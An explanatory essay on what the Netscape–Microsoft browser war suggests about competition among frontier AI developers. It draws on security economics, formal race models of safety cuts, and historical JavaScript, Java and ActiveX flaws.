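# What the first browser war predicts about the race among AI developers

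## What was the first browser war, and why is AI competition compared with it?

The first browser war was a contest between two American software companies, Netscape and Microsoft, over which program people would use to view the World Wide Web. It ran from 1995 to about 2001. Both companies kept releasing new versions with features that the other lacked or soon copied, and Netscape, which began with most of the market, lost nearly all of it. Journalists, economists, security researchers and Microsoft's own chief executive have since used this history to understand competition among AI companies. They draw different lessons from it. The one considered here is that rivals who race to add new abilities may put off making them safe.

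A web page is a document on a computer on the internet, with text, pictures and links to other pages. A browser is a program that fetches and displays web pages. A script is a small program inside a page, which the browser runs on the reader's own machine. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser and gets back with later requests, so that a shop, for example, can remember what a visitor put in the basket. Scripts and cookies made the web far more useful, but they also meant that browsers ran code written by strangers and stored data for them.

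### From Navigator to Explorer

Graphical browsers existed by 1993, and the most influential was Mosaic. In 1994 Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, recruited Mosaic's co-developer Marc Andreessen and much of the Mosaic team to build a better replacement (Computer History Museum, *Browser Wars*). Their company, Netscape, released Navigator in December 1994. Individuals could download it free, but businesses paid. Navigator showed a page's text while its pictures were still loading, which mattered on slow telephone lines. Within four months, three-quarters of internet users had adopted it, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026).

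Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran most personal computers, did not at first see a serious threat. That changed in May 1995, when its co-founder Bill Gates sent his executives a memo titled *The Internet Tidal Wave*. In it, Gates (1995) gave the internet "the highest level of importance" and described a loop in which more users bring more content, which brings more users. He also put Netscape's share of browser usage at 70 percent, in a passage the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted in its antitrust case against Microsoft. Gates thought this share would let Netscape decide which extensions to the web caught on. The larger fear was that programmers would begin to write their software for the browser, which would make it matter less whether a computer ran Windows.

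Microsoft released Internet Explorer in July 1995. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* in the antitrust case against Microsoft describes how the browser caught up with Navigator. The first version was plainly inferior. Microsoft then spent more than $100 million a year on the browser, and its team grew from five or six developers in early 1995 to more than a thousand in 1999. Reviewers praised version 3 in 1996, and some rated it equal to Navigator. After version 4 came out in late 1997, about as many reviewers preferred Explorer as preferred Navigator.

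The two companies were in a feature race, in which rivals try to release new abilities before each other. Netscape added JavaScript, a scripting language, and Microsoft replicated it as JScript. Each company also invented its own formatting commands, including one from Netscape that made text blink and one from Microsoft that made it slide across the screen. Web designers began putting badges on their pages to tell visitors which browser to use.

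Usage shares changed quickly. The table's figures up to 1998 come from the court's findings, as posted on the U.S. Department of Justice website (2006). The last two rows are counts by WebSideStory, a web analytics company, reported in *WebSideStory* (Bekker, 2002).

| Date | Netscape | Internet Explorer | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% | estimates that Microsoft used internally |
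| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | estimates that Microsoft used internally |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | views of advertisements on monitored sites |
| August 2001 | 13% | 87% | visits to monitored sites |
| August 2002 | about 3% | 96% | visits to monitored sites |

These figures are not one continuous series, and Microsoft disputed some of them at trial. Its economist, Richard Schmalensee, preferred a survey that showed Navigator's share steady at 55 or 56 percent from the first to the third quarter of 1997, while the advertising data showed it falling from 75 to 56 percent over the same period. The judge gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's own executives had believed the higher figures. Even the survey showed Explorer gaining steadily in 1997, though at the expense of browsers other than Navigator.

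America Online (AOL), which sold internet access, bought Netscape before the browser war ended. AOL announced the share deal on 24 November 1998, and the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 24th* puts its value at $4.2 billion. The purchase closed on 17 March 1999, according to Mozilla's *America Online Inc. Completes Acquisition of Netscape Communications Corporation*. From July 2002, Explorer's share stayed around 95.5 percent. In the summer of 2004, WebSideStory measured a drop of one percentage point, the first it had ever recorded in Explorer's share, as eWeek reported in *Internet Explorer Dips in Popularity*.

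The judge thought Microsoft needed better features to win, but that it won mainly through distribution. Explorer came with Windows, and Microsoft gave other companies reasons to favour it. Microsoft acknowledged in an internal presentation of February 1998 that many customers saw the two products as equal and had "no strong reason to switch". Explorer's share had also begun to climb steeply months before version 4, the first version to beat Navigator in a significant number of reviews. Gates had already written in his memo that Microsoft needed a decent browser, but that this alone would not make people leave Netscape.

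So the feature race did not decide the browser war, and the war only partly supports the claim that features win markets. It is still relevant to safety, because Microsoft's managers believed they could not compete until they had caught up on features, and that belief is enough to set a development team's priorities.

### The contest among AI developers

The present contest is among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Chan and colleagues name Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main ones. They date the contest from November 2022, when OpenAI, then a fairly small research laboratory, released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Google, whose researchers had published the underlying design five years earlier, treated this as an emergency and released its own chatbot, Bard, later renamed Gemini.

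Four years on, the order of the top models changes within weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs models through a common set of tests, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on 27 October 2026, with 58 points on its index. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was also released in November and scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). A day later, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, which took third place. It was the laboratory's fourth model in seven weeks and scored one point more than the one before it (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). By then, at least four models ranked above Opus 5.5.

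Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the three leaders. In the October index, the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 12 points below the top model, and its weights had not yet been released.

The "features" in this contest are higher scores and new abilities. A model on its own takes in text and returns text. Developers have added web access, so that it can read pages as it works, and memory, so that it can keep facts about a user between conversations. They have also added tools for sending email or running code, and let models work for longer without asking permission. A model that takes actions with such tools is an AI agent. Chan and colleagues describe agents that plan a task in several steps, write programs to carry it out, check the results, correct their own errors and continue for hours.

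New AI capabilities somewhat resemble scripts and cookies in browsers. An agent with web access reads strangers' text and can then act, as a browser with scripts ran strangers' code. But Netscape's programmers added JavaScript to Navigator on purpose and knew roughly what they had added. A new AI model can improve at many things at once, and its developer learns about some of these improvements only by testing.

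AI developers now also compete in the browser market itself. *Browser wars are back with a vengeance* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) used the old name literally when OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas. Atlas is an agentic browser, which is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can read pages and act for the user.

### One history, several lessons

Microsoft was among the first to make the comparison. Fortune (2023) described its chief executive, Satya Nadella, as invoking Gates's memo for the company's turn to AI. The memo is an attractive precedent for a large company with an established business, since it came just before a victory, and its obvious lesson is to move fast.

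Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019) drew almost the opposite lesson in *Better Future through AI*. They compared AI with the earlier growth of computing and the web. In their account, Microsoft's victory cut off competition and browser innovation stopped for several years, until the antitrust case and mobile computing revived it. They want common standards and open markets for AI, so that no company can use its dominance of another part of the industry to force its AI on people. They would also leave consumer-built AI unregulated until regulation is absolutely necessary.

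On that reading, the trouble in the 1990s was too little rivalry, while on the safety reading it was too much. Both can be right, because competition can speed up invention while leaving less room for care. But they lead to conflicting advice, since a government that follows Miikkulainen and colleagues and keeps the AI market open also preserves whatever pressure competition puts on safety work.

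Other writers want to know who will win. Axios points out in *AI race's winner might not yet be born* that the company that would eventually dominate browsers did not exist in 1996. Google released Chrome only in 2008, and by then smartphone apps were taking over part of the browser's role. The most important AI company may likewise not have been founded yet. This lesson is more for investors than for engineers, but Axios adds that the same uncertainty has the richest technology companies "running scared", and fear of displacement is a plausible reason to hurry. Chan and colleagues, writing for antitrust lawyers, doubt that one winner will take everything, because people use several AI products side by side and every use of an AI model costs its provider money, whereas an extra copy of a browser cost almost nothing.

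The security company Trail of Bits makes the comparison closest to the safety question. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), it wrote that agentic browsers mean "starting the security journey over again", because the kinds of weaknesses that web engineers had spent years defending against had come back. It also described agents as a rapid, bolted-on addition to the browser. That description is consistent with haste, but the company compared flaws rather than motives, and its tests could not show whether rivalry caused the haste.

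*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that companies under competitive pressure try to be first to market rather than safest. A company that follows rigorous safety procedures is slower and may lose its customers to one that does not. The paper quotes Nadella at the launch of Microsoft's AI search engine in February 2023: "A race starts today". Its historical example is the Ford Motor Company in the 1960s, which faced growing competition from imported cars and whose president often said that safety did not sell. The browser war is a closer comparison because it also involved software that companies could release quickly, and one of its contestants, Microsoft, is now competing in AI.

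### How to judge the comparison

Much of what makes the comparison appealing has no bearing on safety. In both cases, a newcomer surprised a dominant company, the dominant company's leaders responded with alarm, and a run of quick releases followed. All of that could happen in an industry that took excellent care of its customers. A more useful comparison would identify what led browser makers to put security second, to the extent that they did, and then look for the same causes among AI developers.

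The court's findings contain one possible reason security lost out in the browser war. The judge found that people choose software by what it does because they generally lack the information to judge how its makers designed and built it. If that is the reason, the comparison with AI depends on whether someone who buys access to a model can tell a safe one from an unsafe one. Gates's memo contains another possible reason, the belief that whoever leads early gets to set the standard. Where an early lead in AI lasts only three weeks, that reason for rushing is weaker, even if the two contests look similar. Differences between the contests need the same scrutiny. For example, each use of an AI model costs money, which matters a good deal for prices but may matter very little for safety.

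Scholars have already examined the more famous comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports broad agreement that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon, though the same scholars accept that it could include a military arms race. The paper also describes a model of technology races that takes only the trade-off between power and the risk of catastrophe from the nuclear case, and takes other features, such as the advantage of moving first, from patent races. Similarly, the browser comparison could hold well for agents that read web pages but poorly for the release of new models in general.

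Even if the same causes are at work in the browser war and the AI race, one case can suggest a mechanism but can't show how often racing companies neglect safety. Estimating that would require many races, including uneventful ones in which the rivals took care and nobody wrote a history. A single case also leaves room for other explanations. The web was new in 1995, and engineers make mistakes with new technology even without competitors. The years after the war provide a partial check, since from 2002 to 2004 Explorer had about 95 percent of users and no serious rival. If its security improved in those years, rivalry looks like the cause of the earlier flaws. If the flaws kept appearing, something besides the race was causing them.

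## Why would rivals ship features before making them safe?

A company can leave its product insecure without being careless. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), written just as the browser war was ending, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from technical difficulty. His paper helped start the field of security economics, which studies who pays for security and who suffers when it fails.

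### Why shipping early can pay

Software markets favor large companies. A program gains value as more people use it, through the loop that Gates described in his memo. The first copy may cost millions to make, while further copies cost very little. Customers who have put time and money into one product also find it expensive to leave. According to one result in network economics, the present value of a company's customers should equal what it would cost all of them to switch to a competitor. If a million customers would each have to spend $100 to leave, they are worth $100 million to the company. These effects tend to leave one company with most of the market, so a short delay at the start can cost a company far more than the sales it loses in those months.

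A new platform also has to attract other companies' programmers, and security makes their work harder. According to Anderson, Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support because mandatory security would have made the platform less attractive to application developers. Windows NT did have access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, so the controls often made no difference. Web designers were in a similar position during the browser war, since a browser that refused to run risky scripts would have failed to show pages that worked in its rival.

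Customers could correct this if they could tell how secure software is, but they usually can't. Anderson illustrated the effect with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends six extra months on security may have a better product but no way to charge more for it.

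The usual remedy is independent testing. Anderson had little faith in it, because under the main schemes of the time the vendor paid for the evaluation and could shop around for the easiest evaluator. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over one such scheme, the Common Criteria, and it had not worked satisfactorily in any of them.

Finally, the company that could prevent the harm is often not the one that suffers it. Anderson's best evidence came from a survey of cash-machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The European banks grew careless and stayed that way until epidemics of fraud hit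 them. Computer users also do little to prevent harm to others. The economist Hal Varian had pointed out that someone who would gladly spend $100 to protect their own machine would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

If all of this holds, a company does best to win users first and deal with security later. Anderson summed up this attitude, then associated with Microsoft, as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought it was perfectly rational in many such markets and not a personal failing of Bill Gates.

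Putting off security is harmful because attackers have an advantage once a large product is in use, but customers suffer most of the harm. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, where an attacker finds one and a defender finds 100,000. The defender has only a one-in-ten chance of having found the attacker's bug.

Only part of this argument depends on a race. The hurry to win users and programmers matters most while the market is still open, but after one company has won, buyers still can't judge security and outsiders still suffer the harm. Anderson's account would therefore still hold even if Explorer's security did not improve after Netscape's defeat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI between race dynamics, which push companies to deploy systems before testing them adequately, and corporate indifference, in which a company accepts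 known risks for profit.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modelled part of the argument in *Sell First Fix Later*. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers receive it, so a vendor gains by releasing a buggier product early and patching it later, when the market is larger. In their model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers enters earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and then spends more on patching. Customers can still be better off, because they get the product sooner. This is a fair defence of shipping early when a bug causes a crash or a badly drawn page, but a weaker one when a bug lets someone steal a password, because patching the bug afterwards doesn't undo the theft.

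### A race between two teams

Anderson explained why a company might neglect security, but not how much a close rival increases that neglect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to address a similar question for AI. It assumes that the first true AI would be extremely powerful and possibly dangerous.

In one model of the AI race, each of several competing teams has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

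The payoffs depend on how much the teams mind losing to each other. If the winning team's AI works, that team gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them the lead. Suppose the stronger team chooses safety level s. The weaker team can do one of two things:

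- It can stay behind. The leader wins, and the weaker team expects (1 − e) × s.
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the lead, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − lead. It then wins, and expects just under s − lead.

The weaker team stays behind as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − lead. Rearranged, that condition is s ≤ lead / e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, because its own expected payoff is s. It therefore chooses

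s = min(1, lead / e)

which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of a disaster falls to 60 percent. The leader can't do better in the second case. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, the weaker team could win by cutting its own to just under 0.4. The weaker team would then expect a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it stayed behind. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the weaker team expects about 0.2 whether it cuts its safety to win or stays behind, so it has no reason to cut.

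Both teams lose by cutting safety. At enmity 0.5, if they could agree on complete safety, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the weaker team's from 0.2 to 0.5. Neither team in the model is reckless, and both know the odds, but they end up with a 60 percent chance of disaster because each must allow for what the other could do.

The risk of disaster also depends on how many teams are racing and what they know. Suppose that enmity is 1 and that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent if both know every team's capability. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. Knowledge raises the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to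 stay ahead.

In the model, safety falls when the race is closer or the rivals are more hostile, and in most versions it also falls when there are more rivals. These directions are more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts for any real company.

### How well browsers and AI fit the model

The table sets the model's main assumptions against the two contests.

| Assumption | Browser makers, 1995 to 2001 | AI developers in 2026 |
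|---|---|---|
| One team wins and the race is over | Close to the final result, but the companies competed release by release | The top place has changed hands within weeks, and no release has ended the contest |
| Safety costs speed | True where programmers could either add features or test them | True of long tests before release, less so of work that makes a model both safer and more useful |
| Disaster takes everything from every team | False, since attacks mostly hurt users | Possible for an extreme disaster, false for everyday failures |
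| Only the winner's safety matters | False, since attackers could choose any browser in use | Doubtful, since people use several developers' models at once |
| Teams dislike losing to each other | Strongly true of Microsoft, which feared for Windows | Varies, since rivals can share a market but may distrust each other with powerful AI |
| Teams know each other's capabilities | Largely true, since anyone could try both browsers | True of released models, much less so of unreleased ones |

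Of the race model's assumptions, the one about disaster fits browsers worst. In the model, a team loses everything if its AI fails, yet it still cuts safety. A browser maker lost much less when criminals attacked its users, so it had less reason to be careful. Anderson's argument is the better guide to browser flaws, and probably also to AI failures that harm one customer at a time. The race model is more useful for AI accidents that would ruin the developer along with everyone else.

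The assumption that a team knows how safe its own product is may also not hold for AI developers. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the tests that developers use to find out whether an AI system can do something dangerous. Developers estimate the danger from the highest level that any test has revealed. This estimate is a lower bound, because the system may have abilities that every test missed. Competition can make the estimate worse, since testing is voluntary and a race gives developers less reason to adopt strong tests. If so, an AI developer, like Anderson's car buyer, is partly unable to judge the quality of the product, even though the developer built it.

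Enmity is the one number in the model that companies could change by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the same race, in which the winner gives a share of its profits to good causes. If the share is half and both companies value those causes as highly as their own success, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. In the example above, this doubles safety from 0.2 to 0.4 with the same lead. The pledge only works if each company believes the other would still honour it after becoming enormously rich.

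### Can rivals hold back?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. Real companies choose repeatedly and can respond to each other, and some newer models that account for this reach different conclusions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two companies continually choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced company's technology moves beyond what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that ends their profits permanently. Restraint can then be an equilibrium, and it is easier to sustain when the risk is higher, when safety research moves faster and when companies care more about the distant future. But under some conditions on how companies value future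 profits, permanent racing is the only equilibrium when their technology starts level with safety research. In one version, racing remains possible even if safety research moves almost as fast as development can.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a possible disaster has no effect on whether a company deploys now or waits. Every company has the same expected loss from a disaster, so the loss cancels out when a company compares its choices, and only the prize for going first affects the decision. The two papers disagree about whether greater danger makes companies more careful. The answer depends on what a company expects its rival to do. Holding back might prevent the disaster if the rival would also wait, but not if the rival will deploy anyway.

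*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race in pairs and choose between safe and unsafe development. In a simplified version, each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players expect a payoff of 59 each. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe player would get 121.6 if no disaster happened, and the safe one would get only 5.4. When the risk of disaster is below about 52 percent, both players choose to be unsafe. Above about 92 percent, both choose to be safe. In between, each player does best by copying the other, so neither two safe players nor two unsafe ones have a reason to change. The experiment's main finding was that players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Similarly, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the weaker team's threat to skimp on safety forces the leader to do the same.

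The newer work also complicates the finding that knowledge about capabilities is dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Fudenberg and Koh with showing, in a game between two firms, that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. A leader who can't see its rival's progress may feel less pressure in a single race, but in a long agreement each side has to be able to see whether the other is cheating. Public rankings of AI models could therefore speed up a race but also help firms monitor a truce, although they don't cover models that a company keeps to itself.

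### The case that competition makes products safer

The argument so far assumes that the market doesn't punish unsafe companies much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that as a general rule. They accept that competition has often lowered safety standards, but they attribute this to companies' ability to let others bear the harm from accidents, which regulation can prevent. In some markets, customers and regulators already react to poor safety. Uber and Cruise left the self-driving car business after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. This is a counterexample, though a car hitting a pedestrian is much easier to notice, and to blame on a company, than the theft of a password.

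Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) considered markets, liability law and regulation as reasons for an AI company to be careful. According to a summary by Bova, Müller and Harack, Askell and her colleagues identified legal and economic incentives to cut corners on costly safety standards, compared AI with several other industries, and expected existing competition law to be insufficient on its own. The cash machines support the point about liability, because banks in different countries faced similar fraud and those that had to pay for it were more careful.

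Direct evidence also comes from how quickly software vendors repair flaws. Several vendors' products often share the same flaw, and *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) used differences in the number of affected vendors to estimate the effect of competition. Customers can compare how quickly rival vendors respond, and this pressure brought a patch forward by about 52 days on average. Any vendor with the same flaw, rival or not, also adds pressure because its patch shows attackers where to look, and this brought a patch forward by about 24 days. The published article, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), also found that both rivals and non-rivals affected patching times.

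So competition can improve security after release. But this fits *Sell First Fix Later* quite well, since a competing company in that model ships more bugs at first and also puts more into fixing them. Patching times can't show how many flaws a product had at release, or whether its makers knew about them.

*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) found nearly the opposite effect among browsers. It examined 586 flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016, taking 100 days on average. Patches came about five days sooner when the market had one fewer competitor. Vendors with a dominant share were slower, although that result was statistically clear in only one of the two kinds of regression. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found the same general pattern in data from 2009 to 2018.

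Jo's explanation is a model in which browsers are free and users choose them by security. Each company's investment in security is

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where n is the number of companies, B is the share of users who would never switch, a is the revenue from each user and φ measures the cost of security. With one company, the formula gives zero, because no user can leave. Investment is highest with two companies, and with five it is 20 percent lower, since each has less to gain from every improvement. Loyal users reduce it as well: if three-quarters of users would never switch, investment is half what it would be if all of them might. The assumption that users choose by security is a strong one, and it is exactly what Anderson denied.

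The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues counted vendors that shared a flaw, across many kinds of software, from 2000 to 2003. Jo counted companies in one market, and three-quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer, so those findings apply mainly to Microsoft. Neither study covers the years when Netscape and Microsoft were adding features fastest. The studies agree most closely on the effect of publicity. In Jo's data, timely public disclosure brought patches forward by around 50 days, ten times the effect of removing a competitor. Vendors seem to work faster when outsiders can see the flaw, as one would expect from Anderson's argument about ignorant buyers.

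### Five expectations

These arguments lead to five expectations about browsers and AI. Each could be wrong, and some could come true without a race.

1. Companies will ship features with flaws that they know about and have not solved. Early users are valuable and a patch can come later. Flaws that nobody knew about don't count, because new technology has those anyway. If companies regularly held back a feature that a rival already offered until they had fixed a known flaw, this expectation would fail.

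2. Default settings will favour whoever pays. A default is what a product does unless the user changes it, and most of the money may come from someone other than the user. Jo reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, got more than 90 percent of its revenue from search-engine royalties. A company that chose a protective default at the expense of its main source of income, without outside pressure, would be evidence against this.

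3. Accidental behaviour will become permanent. Once other companies have built products around a quirk, removing it breaks their work and gives customers a reason to leave. This would be wrong if companies could correct early mistakes later at little cost.

4. Serious spending on safety will follow visible harm. The European banks improved after fraud had become an epidemic, and software vendors patch faster when a flaw is public. Large spending before any public failure would count against it, provided that the money changed what the company released.

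5. A winner with locked-in customers will stop improving its product. Jo's formula gives this result for security, and Internet Explorer's stagnation after 2001 is the standard example for browsers. In AI, the test requires a company whose customers can't easily leave, and a dominant developer that kept improving quickly in that position would contradict the expectation.

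## What did the race do to browser security?

Between 1995 and 1997, Netscape and Microsoft turned the browser from a program that displayed documents into one that ran other people's software and carried credit card numbers. They did this mainly by adding JavaScript, Java, ActiveX and encryption. Researchers found serious flaws in all four, but the companies built them at very different speeds, which makes it easier to judge how much of the trouble came from haste. There were at least two other causes: nobody had much experience of running strangers' programs on millions of home computers, and American law limited the encryption that companies could export.

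### JavaScript

Netscape hired the programmer Brendan Eich in April 1995 to put a scripting language into Navigator. According to *JavaScript*, a history of the language (Wirfs-Brock and Eich, 2020), the company had recently turned down a low offer from Microsoft and expected a direct attack. It was also about to license Java, a more demanding language from the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Many people at Sun and Netscape doubted that Navigator needed a second language, or that Netscape could have one ready for the test version due in September. Eich wrote a prototype in ten days in May to show that Netscape could meet that deadline.

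Eich built a demonstration in those ten days, then had the summer to connect it to web pages. In August, Netscape froze the features for Navigator 2.0, so JavaScript 1.0 consisted of whatever worked or nearly worked by then. Shortly before the final release in March 1996, Eich said the language had been "too much of a one-man show" and that Navigator 2.0 would contain many annoying little bugs. For most of 1996, he was still the only person at Netscape working full-time on the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs scripts. The version released in August 1996 was still mostly prototype code.

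Eich then wanted to rebuild the engine, but his managers wanted him to write a specification first, partly because Microsoft was criticizing Netscape for not having one. He left the office and rewrote the core of the engine at home in two weeks.

The main security question for JavaScript was which pages a script could read. Suppose someone has logged in to their bank in one window and is reading a stranger's page in another. If a script on the stranger's page can read the bank's window, it can copy the account balance, or the password as the customer types it, and send it to the stranger. Browsers prevent this with the same-origin policy. Before a script on one page reads or changes another page, the browser checks that both came from the same site, so two windows from the bank can still share data. Browsers in the 1990s compared the servers' domain names, while modern browsers also compare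 the protocol and port number.

The earliest versions of JavaScript had no same-origin policy. *Security of Web Browser Scripting Languages* (Anupam and Mayer, 1998) reports that a script could at first follow a user's browsing in another window, read the list of pages already visited and look through the directories on the user's disk. It could also upload a file if the attacker knew where the file was. Browser makers usually fixed these problems by restricting the feature involved, and the same-origin policy began as one of these fixes.

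The rule was not enough. In 1997 Anupam and Mayer, who worked at Bell Laboratories, found a way around it in Navigator 2, 3 and 4:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, where a script opens a second window. The attacker can control its size and position so that the user is less likely to notice it.
2. Both windows show pages from the attacker's site, so the browser lets the second window refer to the first.
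3. A script in the second window inserts code into the first, using a web address that contains a script instead of a location. Navigator did not apply its access rules to such code, which kept running when the user moved on to another site.
4. The inserted code reads each new page, including any passwords and card numbers, and passes the data to the second window, which sends it to the attacker.

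Encrypting the connection did not help, because the script read the data inside the browser, before encryption or after decryption. Netscape's patch in Navigator 3.02 did not stop a similar attack, which planted code that ran whenever the user left a page.

Internet Explorer 3 did not stop one window from reading another in this way, so the attack didn't require the trick with the address. The attacker's window could copy whatever appeared in the other window.

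With no specification to work from, Microsoft's programmers ran test versions of Explorer 3 on thousands of websites and copied Navigator's behaviour wherever the results differed, as Wirfs-Brock and Eich describe. This method finds missing features but probably not missing security restrictions, since an honest website has no reason to spy on another site. Copying Navigator also made Microsoft give up some separation between pages. Explorer had originally isolated frames, which are sections of a window that show different documents, but Microsoft re-engineered it to let frames exchange data freely, as Navigator did.

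Anupam and Mayer argued that designing security into JavaScript from the start would have prevented many of these flaws. No one had documented what scripts were allowed to do. Their proposal borrowed from older work on secure operating systems, and an earlier language, Safe-Tcl, already ran untrusted scripts in isolation. So the ideas existed, but one programmer with a summer to finish a language had little time to apply them. JavaScript is therefore good evidence that haste causes flaws, but weaker evidence that companies knowingly ship them, because someone working that fast may not have thought of the problem.

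### Java

Sun spent several years developing Java before releasing it in mid-1995. A Java program in a web page, called an applet, was supposed to run in a sandbox, a restricted environment isolated from the rest of the computer. In Navigator, an applet could not read the user's files and could contact only the server it came from. Sun had thought about safety from early on. *HotJava*, Sun's description of its own browser's security, called safety one of the most important technical challenges and set out several layers of defence.

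Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, nevertheless found many flaws in both Sun's browser and Navigator 2.0. One flaw let an applet contact machines that should have been off limits. Directory servers translate the names of computers on the internet into numerical addresses. When an applet tried to contact a named machine, the browser looked up the addresses listed for that name and for the applet's home server. It allowed the connection if the two lists had any address in common.

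An attacker could defeat this check by running a directory server that returned false addresses. When the applet looked up a name that the attacker controlled, the server would return two addresses, the applet's real home and a machine inside the victim's company. Because the home address was on both lists, the browser let the applet connect to the company's machine. The applet was running on an employee's computer, so it was already behind the company's firewall. The Princeton researchers built an applet that did this and then used an old flaw in mail software to run commands on the target.

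A more serious attack depended on how Java and Navigator worked together. Java trusted programs on the user's disk more than programs from the internet. Another researcher, David Hopwood, found that an attacker could make Java load a program from any location on the disk. Dean and colleagues realized that Navigator saved downloaded files there to speed up later visits. An applet could make Navigator download a hostile program. The applet could then work out the name of the saved file and run it with all of the user's privileges.

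Dean and colleagues blamed the flaws on design methods as well as programming errors. Neither browser's documentation contained a formal statement of what applets were allowed to do. Java had a central component for checking permissions, but if a programmer forgot to call it, the applet got access. A safer design would have refused access by default.

Sun also shipped at least one flaw it had been warned about. The Princeton group had told Sun that applets could leak information to outsiders through name lookups, and Sun replied that it would fix this. The leak remained in Sun's 1.0 development kit and in Navigator 2.0, and Netscape patched it later. This fits the expectation that companies ship known flaws, although this one was less dangerous than the attacks that took over a machine.

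Java had serious security holes despite years of preparation and an explicit concern for safety, but most of those years were Sun's. Netscape announced its plan to license Java in May 1995 and shipped it in Navigator ten months later, and the attack through saved files exploited the connection between the two companies' products. Users had noticed the rush. In November 1995, Weinstein, a Netscape engineer, pointed out that the company had been shipping a corrected applet security model for over a month. A critic replied that the test versions of Navigator 2.0 were so full of bugs that he wondered about the security code (exchange recorded in Weinstein 1995).

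Netscape later made the sandbox more flexible. *Politeness Pays as Secure Java Asks for Privileges* (1996) describes a system planned for Navigator 4.0 that would give an applet only the permissions it needed. For example, a game could update its high-score file but not read the user's bank statement. The article discusses the work of a Princeton group that included Wallach and Felten, who had helped find the original holes.

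### ActiveX

Microsoft's counterpart to the applet was the ActiveX control, a program that Explorer could download from a web page. A control had no sandbox, so it could do almost anything an installed program could do, including erasing files. Microsoft relied instead on Authenticode, a system of digital signatures that identified a control's publisher. Signatures let users refuse programs from unknown publishers and helped investigators find who was responsible for harmful ones. They did not limit what a program could do once the user had accepted it.

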